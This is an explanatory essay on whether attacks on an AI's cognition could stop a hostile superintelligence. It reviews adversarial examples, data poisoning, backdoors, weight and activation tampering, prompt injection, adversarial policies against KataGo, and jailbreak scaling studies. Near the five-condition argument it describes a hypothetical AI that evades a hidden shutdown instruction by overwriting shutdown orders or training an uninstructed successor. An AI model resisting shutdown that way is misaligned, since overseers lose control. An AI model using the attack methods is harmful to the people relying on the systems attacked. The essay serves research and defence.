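# Could a superintelligent AI be defeated by attacking its cognition? Adversarial inputs, data poisoning and tampering with a model's internals

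## What attacking an AI's cognition means

An attack on an AI system's cognition is a deliberate attempt to corrupt how it turns information into decisions. The attacker may target the system's inputs, its training data, the numbers that store what it learned, or its calculations as it runs. Most research on such attacks is called adversarial machine learning and treats them as a danger to people who rely on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies the attacks to help organisations defend against them.

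A smaller debate is about whether people could use the same weaknesses to stop a hostile superintelligence by corrupting how it thinks. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, and the debate does not assume that one exists yet. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined developers training a secret shutdown instruction into a model and hiding it so well that the model could not find it by examining itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the nonprofit FAR.AI, left open the possibility that even superintelligent systems can never be made robust against attack. *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, bluntly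 answers "No" and calls the expectation of a critical flaw "Hollywood logic". The flaws it names, though, are a lack of creativity and an inability to understand love, which are different from an input that makes a trained network malfunction. Understanding how such an input works requires some idea of how a network works.

### How a model is trained, stored and run

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large stacks of very simple arithmetic. Each unit in the stack takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

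a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are numbers from the input or from units earlier in the stack. The w's and the offset b are the weights, which are learned numbers that stay the same from one input to the next and determine how the network responds. The result, a, is an activation, a temporary number that the network recomputes for each input.

Nobody types the weights in. They start at random values. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output was with a number called the loss, L, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

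w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. For the language models behind chatbots, the examples are stretches of text, and the basic task is to predict the word most likely to come next, as MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) explains.

Learning to predict text is only the first stage of training. Vassilev and colleagues use InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as their example. It learned first from a huge quantity of low-quality internet text, then from a small set of ideal answers. A second network learned from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and further training adjusted the main model's weights to favour answers that this network scored highly. One estimate that the taxonomy cites puts the ideal amount of training text for a model with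 520 billion weights at 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The finished model's behaviour is encoded in its weights, not written by an engineer. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) contrasts this with ordinary software, where people write explicit instructions. Training and testing a network on particular cases gives developers limited assurance about all the others, and they cannot make it error-free with a short patch. An AI that books travel, for example, contains no line of code reading "prefer the cheaper flight" for a defender to inspect or a saboteur to delete.

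After training, the developer saves the weights as a file. A computer runs the model by loading that file into memory and doing the arithmetic. Anyone who copies the file has copied the model. Usually, the weights do not change while the model answers questions, and the computer discards the activations afterwards. However, the software that serves language models caches some activations between tokens to avoid recomputing them for every new one.

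Two additions, a chain of thought and an agent program, turn such a model into something that can act. A chain of thought is text that a language model writes for itself before it answers, with each token becoming input for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that, in the year before its publication, developers made large gains by letting systems use more computing power on intermediate steps like these. An agent is a program that sends a model a prompt, carries out whatever action the model's output calls for, and puts the result into the next prompt, repeating this until it finishes the task.

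A customer asks a travel-booking agent for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo and a hotel near the harbour. The agent's program passes the request to the model along with the travel company's standing instructions. The model writes some reasoning and then a search command. The program runs the search, pastes in the text of several hotel pages, and asks the model what to do next. After a dozen such rounds, the agent pays with the customer's card. The company's instructions, the customer's wishes and the hotels' advertising have all reached the model as one stream of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language models to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

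### Four places to attack

An AI model's output is F(x; w), where x is the input and w the weights. Training on data D produces the weights, so w = Train(D). An attacker who wants a different output can therefore change the input x, the training data D, the weights w after training, or the activations that arise while the model computes F.

Changing the input takes the least access. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* describes adversarial attacks as feeding a system inputs designed to make it err, which is how weak programs have beaten a Go-playing system that beats the best humans. An adversarial input to the travel agent might be a sentence on a hotel's own web page, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This technique, called prompt injection, doesn't require the hotelier to access the travel company's computers. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish query access,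 the ability to send the system messages, from resource control, the ability to alter a document or page that the system will read.

What an attacker knows about the system is separate from what the attacker can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Training computes how the loss L changes with each weight. An attacker who knows the weights can use the same mathematics to compute ∂L/∂x, how the loss changes with each part of the input x, and then change the input in the direction that does the most harm. A stolen copy of the weights is therefore useful even to an attacker who can only send the system text.

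Data poisoning is the alteration of training data so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. It requires no contact with the finished system. Developers gather text from the web, so anyone who publishes pages that they later collect controls a small part of D. A hotel chain, for example, could post doctored reviews on travel forums. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attack usually requires influence over both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the later input, to present the trigger. Poisoned data has no effect if it arrives after training has ended. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that a system that keeps learning while in use remains vulnerable.

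Changing a model's stored weights requires write access, which people can get in ordinary ways. Some developers sell a service that lets customers train a model further on their own data. Others publish the weights, so anyone can alter a copy and offer it for download. A travel company that builds its agent on an altered copy inherits the changes, while the original and other people's copies of it stay the same. An intruder might also alter the file on the developer's own machines, or cause a bit flip, a change to one stored binary digit, in the memory that holds the weights.

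Interference with the running computation leaves the file alone. The best-known method is activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model works:

a′ = a + αv

Now a stands for a whole list of activations, v is a list of the same length pointing in the chosen direction, and α sets how hard to push. If v matches an idea, such as a particular city, the travel agent's searches might drift towards that city for as long as the push lasts. Normally only whoever controls the machine or the software running the model can do this. Outsiders may have other routes. Gwern, in *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, lists a 2026 paper by Yamamoto and Matsuura on bit flips in the shared cache of language-model servers, which holds temporary data and is separate from the weights. The chain of thought is a target too, because altered reasoning feeds into everything the model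 writes after it.

### Four effects

The word "attack" covers very different outcomes. Vassilev and colleagues sort them by the attacker's goal: an availability breakdown stops people from getting timely use of the system, an integrity violation makes it produce what the attacker wants, a privacy compromise leaks information, and misuse enablement gets around the owner's restrictions. These categories are too broad to show whether an attack could stop a system, because two of them each contain two quite different results.

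A single error is one wrong output from a system that otherwise works. The travel agent misreads a date and books 12 March instead of 21 March, then handles the next customer correctly. In a general loss of ability, it confuses airports, currencies and dates for every customer, and more time to think does not help. In a halt, it stops producing anything useful. For example, it returns blank replies or repeats the same search without ever booking. Redirection leaves the agent as competent as before but makes it act for the attacker. It finds the flight and fills in the forms correctly, but books the customer into the attacker's hotel.

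The taxonomy classes the wrong date and the wrong hotel as integrity violations, and the muddled agent and the frozen one as availability breakdowns. Yet the agent that books the wrong hotel may be more dangerous than it was before the attack, while the one that misread a date has hardly changed. An attacker can also block one capability and leave the rest, for example by injecting text that forbids a model to use its search tool.

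How long an attack's effect lasts depends a lot on what the attacker altered. Hostile text on a hotel's web page affects an agent only while the page is in its input, unless the agent has saved the text to longer-term memory. Corrupted weights affect every task until somebody restores a clean copy.

### Other ways to stop or sway a system

Cutting the power stops a model but leaves its weights intact on the disk, so the travel agent will behave as it did before when the electricity returns. Deleting the file removes one copy of the weights and leaves any others unchanged. Both attack the means of running the model. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar line when they leave attacks on the platform under an AI system to ordinary cybersecurity. The distinction depends on what the attacker changes, not how they get in. An intruder who breaks into a server and switches it off has attacked the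 platform, but the same break-in becomes an attack on the model's cognition if the intruder alters the weights.

Persuasion is harder to separate, because it too works through the input. If somebody shows the travel agent a genuine notice that the airline has cancelled the flight, the agent rebooks because its processing works. If the notice is forged, the agent may reason correctly from it and still end up wrong. The forged notice fits the definition of an adversarial input, since the forger chose it to make the system err, but it exploits ignorance of the facts, which can affect any reasoner, human or machine. Success with forgeries is therefore weak evidence of defects peculiar to neural networks.

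Jailbreaking, or getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question, is the most common source of confusion. It removes a restriction but leaves the chatbot's abilities intact. If the travel agent's owner has forbidden it to discuss politics and a customer coaxes an opinion out of it, it can still book flights as well as before. MIT Technology Review treated jailbreaking together with prompt injection, and the techniques overlap. Jailbreaks are evidence that carefully chosen text can override trained behaviour, but they are not by themselves evidence that text can disable a system.

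### The argument as five conditions

People could stop a hostile superintelligence in this way only if at least one attack meets five conditions. The same attack must meet all five, because a flaw that can be exploited only by changing the weights is no use to somebody who can deliver only text. An attack's chance of success is the chance that the first condition holds, times the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. An attacker may have many attacks to try, though, and needs only one to succeed.

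1. A flaw exists. Some input, training example, change to the weights or disturbance of the activations would make the system fail badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability with surprising errors that few humans would make. The condition asks whether a superintelligence would have errors of that kind too, and serious ones.

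2. The attacker can find it. The number of possible inputs is astronomically large, so the existence of a bad one does not put it in anybody's hands. What matters here is how much the attacker knows about the system and whether the attacker can practise on it, on a copy or on something similar.

3. The attack reaches the system. Text has to get into what the system reads, poisoned data into what it learns from, and altered weights or activations onto the machines where it runs.

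4. The effect is to disable. The system halts, or loses so much ability that it can no longer pursue its aims. A single error falls short of this. So does redirection, unless the new goal amounts to stopping.

5. The system and its copies do not recover. Somebody, or the system itself, might restart it, load a clean backup or filter out the harmful input, and a copy elsewhere might never have met the attack. Aaronson raised this difficulty about the hidden shutdown instruction. Even if a model could not detect the instruction, it might wrap itself in code that overwrites any output resembling an order to shut itself down, or train a second AI that has the same goals and lacks the instruction.

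## Inputs that make a superhuman system blunder

Researchers have tested the first two conditions, that a flaw exists and that an attacker can find it, most thoroughly with adversarial inputs. They began with programs that label images, where the mathematics is simplest, and moved on to programs that play the board game Go better than any person.

### A small change chosen to do harm

Take a photograph x that a model correctly labels as a cat. The attacker adds a change d, which has one entry for each number in x, and looks for the d that makes the loss as large as possible:

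maximise L(F(x + d; w), y) over every d with |dᵢ| ≤ e for all i

Here y is the correct label, and the bound e keeps the change to each pixel too small to matter to a person. Without the bound, the attacker could paint a dog over the cat, and "dog" would then be the correct answer.

Finding the very worst d takes a long search, but one calculation gives a good approximation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

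d = e · sign(∂L/∂x)

The attack changes every pixel by the same amount, e, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph with an e of 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. It was also used on a network that read handwritten digits, with an e of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered that much, but the network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

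A simple example shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A photograph scores 4. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 10, from 4 to −6, and the model no longer answers "cat". In general, the total shifts by e × m × n, where e is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

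If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically move by about 0.1, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore be very reliable on noisy photographs and still fail on one that an attacker has altered by no more than the noise does. The attacker's best shift also depends on the number of inputs, and with 100 pixels instead of 10,000 it would be only 0.1.

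### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial inputs to deep networks being nearly linear, whereas early accounts had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Engineers build networks largely out of nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, so the arithmetic of the cat example roughly applies to them too. On this account, adversarial inputs fill broad regions, and almost any large enough step in the right direction will find one.

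*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the linear account. The output of many networks is exactly linear within small regions of input space and changes slope at the borders between them. If the linear account were right, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was significantly less linear between them than in a random direction. The accumulation of small effects still explains why a linear model fails, but a deep network's failures seem to need a further explanation.

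*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the training data. A photograph of a cat shows ears and a tail, which remain recognisable after a tiny change to every pixel. It also contains faint patterns, invisible to people, that are correlated with cats but that such a change can reverse. Both help predict the label, so ordinary training teaches the model to use both.

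To make this precise, they define a feature f as any number computed from the image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if the agreement survives the worst change that the attacker may make:

E[min over d of y · f(x + d)] > 0

The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues have in mind pass the first test and fail the second.

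Their main experiment used a training set with labels that look wrong to people. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection in ten classes, and altered each one slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class. They then gave it that class as its label, so a picture anyone would call a cat might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on untouched, correctly labelled ones. When the wrong classes were picked at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original pictures. In a harsher version, each class had one fixed wrong label, so a network that relied on ears and tails would have called every cat a dog. The new network still got 43.7% right, and the fragile features seem to be the only plausible source of that accuracy.

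The result shows that such features exist and carry real information, but not that they cause every adversarial input. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial inputs that do not exploit these features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the features may be useful only under one training method. It measured usefulness across several methods, and the fragile features did much worse.

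The disagreement matters for the first condition. If fragile features help any accurate predictor, making a model more accurate will not by itself remove them. If they are partly a by-product of one training method, another method might produce fewer.

### Why one attack works on many models

An adversarial input designed to make one network fail often makes another fail too, even if the second has a different design and learned from different examples. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights in the directions that affect their answers. They tested a deep network and a much simpler model on the same adversarially altered images of digits. When both models got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

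Ilyas and colleagues propose that attacks transfer between networks because the networks share fragile features. To test this, they trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, which a network can learn from only by picking up the original network's fragile features. The designs that scored best were also fooled most often by attacks made on the original network. An attacker with no access to the target may therefore be able to develop an attack on a substitute, provided that the two learned from similar data.

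Transfer also undermines an obvious defence of letting several networks vote. When Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, the group still had an error rate of 87.9% on attacks aimed at only one of them.

### Training on attacks

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns and train it to give the right answer anyway. In place of the ordinary loss, training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change:

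minimise over w the average of [ max over |dᵢ| ≤ e of L(F(x + d; w), y) ]

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by their one-step attack, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong. The improved network remained badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes.

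Nobody can compute the inner maximum in this formula exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack they already have. The model learns to resist that attack and perhaps similar ones, but this doesn't guarantee that it will resist attacks invented later. The clearest evidence on this question comes from Go.

### How a weak program beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

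KataGo, a free Go program, was for several years the strongest that anyone could download. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before choosing a move, KataGo searches through possible continuations. Each step of that search is called a visit, and more visits mean stronger play. KataGo learned by playing against itself, using more than 15,000 days of computing on V100 graphics chips.

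Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's weights and had the adversary play against it repeatedly, learning only from its own moves. The adversary had no access to the weights, but it could query KataGo's network on any position, without limit, and it used the outputs to look ahead. Because the adversary started from random weights and had no chance at first, they began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player.

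The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different adversary with a much more serious attack.

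This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo using 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour a move on good home equipment, the adversary still won 72%, though over only 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats professionals, so the adversary wins only by exploiting a weakness particular to KataGo.

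In this attack, the adversary makes a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and starts filling its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties of its own, as an amateur would. Instead, it plays elsewhere, the adversary captures the ring, and KataGo loses so many stones at once that it loses the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

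The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects the error arises because the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a branching tree but goes wrong when the stones close into a loop. Wang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, and then a few diverged sharply at layer 26. This is suggestive, but it doesn't fully explain the error.

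Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the project. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

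Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, also beat two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those figures are low, probably because its look-ahead still predicted the replies KataGo would make and so mispredicted the other programs' moves. People adapt to a new opponent more easily. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The public cannot inspect the weights of Golaxy or FineArt.

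### Three defences

KataGo's developers had not designed it to withstand attack, so it was reasonable to hope that it could be fixed. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because beating an old adversary is weak evidence that a defence works.

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence. Since December 2022, they have started a small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary for another 1,155 chip-days, and its win rate rose back to 47% against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

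Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo that had more than twice as much of this training, and beat those too. One of their adversaries exploited a new weakness with what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

For the second defence, they trained KataGo against the current adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Given at least 16 visits, each new KataGo could usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. But KataGo remained vulnerable to new adversaries, and it got worse at ordinary Go. With both at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games.

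The third defence replaced the network's design. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods and so might miss a ring that spans half the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games, and a version with further training won 78%.

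| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Fresh adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023), gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023), cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
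| Cyclic positions in training (May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race, last adversary trained further | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race, first separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race, second separate adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues put the original adversary's share of computation at 10%, a little below Wang and colleagues' 14%. The 467% in the last row makes the attack look harder than it was, because the transformer had little training and most of the adversary's computation went into the original attack on KataGo.

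The defences helped somewhat, since attacks on the defended programs often won fewer games when the program searched longer. The first separate adversary in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But none of the defended programs met Tseng and colleagues' minimum standard, which was that a program should not lose through blunders an ordinary human player would avoid. Nearly all of the successful attacks were further variations on the ring. These variations look much the same to a person and are equally easy to answer, but a network that had learned to handle some of them still failed against new ones.

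### KataGo since 2024

Later work has focused on the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut an adversary program's measured success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The adversary still succeeded nearly a quarter of the time by exploiting a mistake that amateurs don't make.

In summer 2026, the KataGo project released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, switched to them and reported stronger play with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The experience with the earlier vision transformer is a reason not to treat fewer misreadings in normal games as evidence that the new networks would resist a newly trained adversary.

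A match that July puts the size of the flaw in perspective. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He played well, but the conditions also helped him a good deal. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, and then protected his lead.

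In August Ke Jie, a former champion who lost 3–0 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, as if they barely knew the game. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that this works even when the program gets nine extra stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known. His claim about AlphaGo is bravado that can't be tested, but Pelrine did use the flaw to beat KataGo on the public server after giving it nine stones. By comparison, the best player in the world needs two stones from KataGo to win by skill, although the games involved different versions and settings, so the comparison is rough.

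### How much the Go case proves

Wang and colleagues' adversary had advantages that an attacker on a hostile system might lack. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so the adversary could lose a huge number of games without KataGo learning from them. It could query the network without limit. Every game began afresh and ended in a clear win or loss, which gave immediate feedback on whether the adversary was improving. Tseng and colleagues suggest removing the first advantage by updating the defended program while the attacker is still learning.

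An attacker who has to practise on a stand-in for the target may do much worse. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended agents and tested each against 432 attackers with different training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. Surviving old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, and an attack tuned on a stand-in may fail on the real target. Pelrine did beat programs he had not trained on, so attacks can transfer, but those programs had all learned in much the same way and shared the same blind spot.

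Tseng and colleagues point out that Go ought to be one of the easiest places to build a robust system. The best programs are far above human level, while image classifiers and language models had struggled to reach it when they wrote. An attacker can make only a few hundred different moves at any turn. Because Go is a contest, programs already train against an opponent that is trying to win. Defenders also had a known attack to start from, simple enough to explain to a beginner. If superhuman skill automatically brought robustness, it should have done so here. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to study, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before they trained a program to look for them.

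Go's narrowness also handicaps KataGo, though. A beginner who hears "capture the stones inside the ring" can defend at once. KataGo can't understand that advice, and even after many practice games it learns the defense unevenly. A system that could read about the attack, or notice that it kept losing in the same way, might close the gap faster. Neither set of Go experiments tested such a system or showed that the flaw is permanent. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would require too many resources, and Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully.

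The damage is also limited. One blunder decides the game, the worst an error can do in Go, but KataGo keeps running and starts the next game as strong as before. The same attack will work again on a frozen copy, but once the developers retrain KataGo, the attacker has to practise again, which requires access to the new version.

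## Whether more capable systems are harder to fool

Language models vary in size and ability, so researchers can test whether robustness rises with either. The evidence differs depending on whether "harder to fool" means that a more capable model fails less often, takes more effort to attack, or can resist any attacker less capable than itself.

Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks and prompt injections, which make a model break its rules but don't usually stop it working. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests or scenarios in which an attack succeeds. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker is allowed, so results from different tests are rarely comparable.

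### Size and failure rates

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) make the most direct case that larger models are harder to fool. They studied models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and asked how far an attacker can shift the task before the model fails. For a simplified one-layer network, they proved that the tolerable shift grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the width of the attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different places in the text. A network with heads four times as wide can therefore tolerate about twice the shift.

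Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion weights. They flipped the labels on some of the examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still got 70% of its answers right. In one family of models, given eight examples, that share rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion-weight model slightly beat the 7-billion-weight one. The exact values are doubtful, since some are above 0.5, the highest share the team describes testing. The measure also partly favors more capable models regardless of robustness, because a model that can't reach 70% even with correct examples scores about zero.

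Two other studies found that the benefit of size depends on the kind of disturbance. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split text into unusual tokens, which left the words the same but changed the model's input. The relative loss of performance fell from 14.65% to 10.84% as models grew, with most of the improvement between 4 and 8 billion weights. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) corrupted the chain of thought. Robustness to arithmetic errors rose from about 0.42 in the smallest models to between 0.80 and 0.90 in those with more than 500 billion weights. Superfluous steps did little harm at any size, so size seems to help most when noticing the problem takes skill.

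In other studies, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models, the networks that learn from human comparisons to score a chatbot's answers. They edited bad answers until the reward model scored them above good ones. They tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and the 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust. In a separate test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer, and this raised the score more often in larger models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that larger ones tended to be safer, but with so few models the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Two models of similar size differed widely. Attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time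 against a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest test of AI agents, a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 leading models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to it. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable on average, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but was not correspondingly more robust.

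These results suggest that larger models are somewhat harder to fool, but that differences in training can easily outweigh the effect of size. Most of the controlled comparisons used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems.

### What an attack costs

A model that fails as often as another might still be safer if each failure takes the attacker more work. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues measured attacks by the computation they required in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. They used three methods to attack three sizes of the model Qwen2.5, with up to ten steps for each harmful request. The table compares the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) with the largest (7 billion).

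| Method of attack | Computation to break half the requests, in trillions of operations | Increase | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's weights | 20.0 → 399.7 | 20 times | 99% → 73% |
| Rewriting by a second language model | 15.5 → 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% → 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 → 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% → 94% |

The larger model was clearly more robust to the first method, since fewer attacks succeeded in the end. It was nearly as vulnerable as the smallest model to the other two methods, which required fewer resources.

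The increases in compute make the larger model look harder to fool than it was. Running a network takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of weights and L the number of tokens. The larger model has about 15 times as many weights, so each try takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no more robust. This explains most of the twentyfold increase. The methods that need less compute spend some of it running other models of a fixed size, so their totals rise by less than 15 times. An increase of 2.8 times may therefore reflect no extra resistance. Someone attacking a model through a company's website doesn't run it themselves, and would probably care more about the number of tries.

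Training again had a large effect. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, from successive stages of its training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of instruction training, 67% after the second and 90% after the third, which produces the final version, the kind developers normally release.

They also optimised text against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried it on a newer model with 8 billion weights. It worked on only 15% of requests, and more computation did not raise that rate. Practising on a smaller model therefore helped the attacker somewhat, but much less than access to the target itself.

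### When the target is more capable than the attacker

People who attacked a superintelligence would be less capable than their target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this situation by having language models try to jailbreak one another. They tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 models as attackers and 29 as targets, and first removed the safety training that would have made the attackers refuse. Each attacker tried to get each target to comply with 50 harmful requests, using four automated methods that imitate human testers, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro score, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

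More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. The best attacker scored about 0.62 on the exam. Attack success declined gradually as targets' scores approached that level and fell sharply above it.

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to each target that predicts the attack success rate s from the attacker's exam score a and the target's score t:

logit(s) = k × [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

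The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for much more than one from 50% to 51%. The difference in square brackets is the capability gap, which is negative when the target is the more capable of the two. The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

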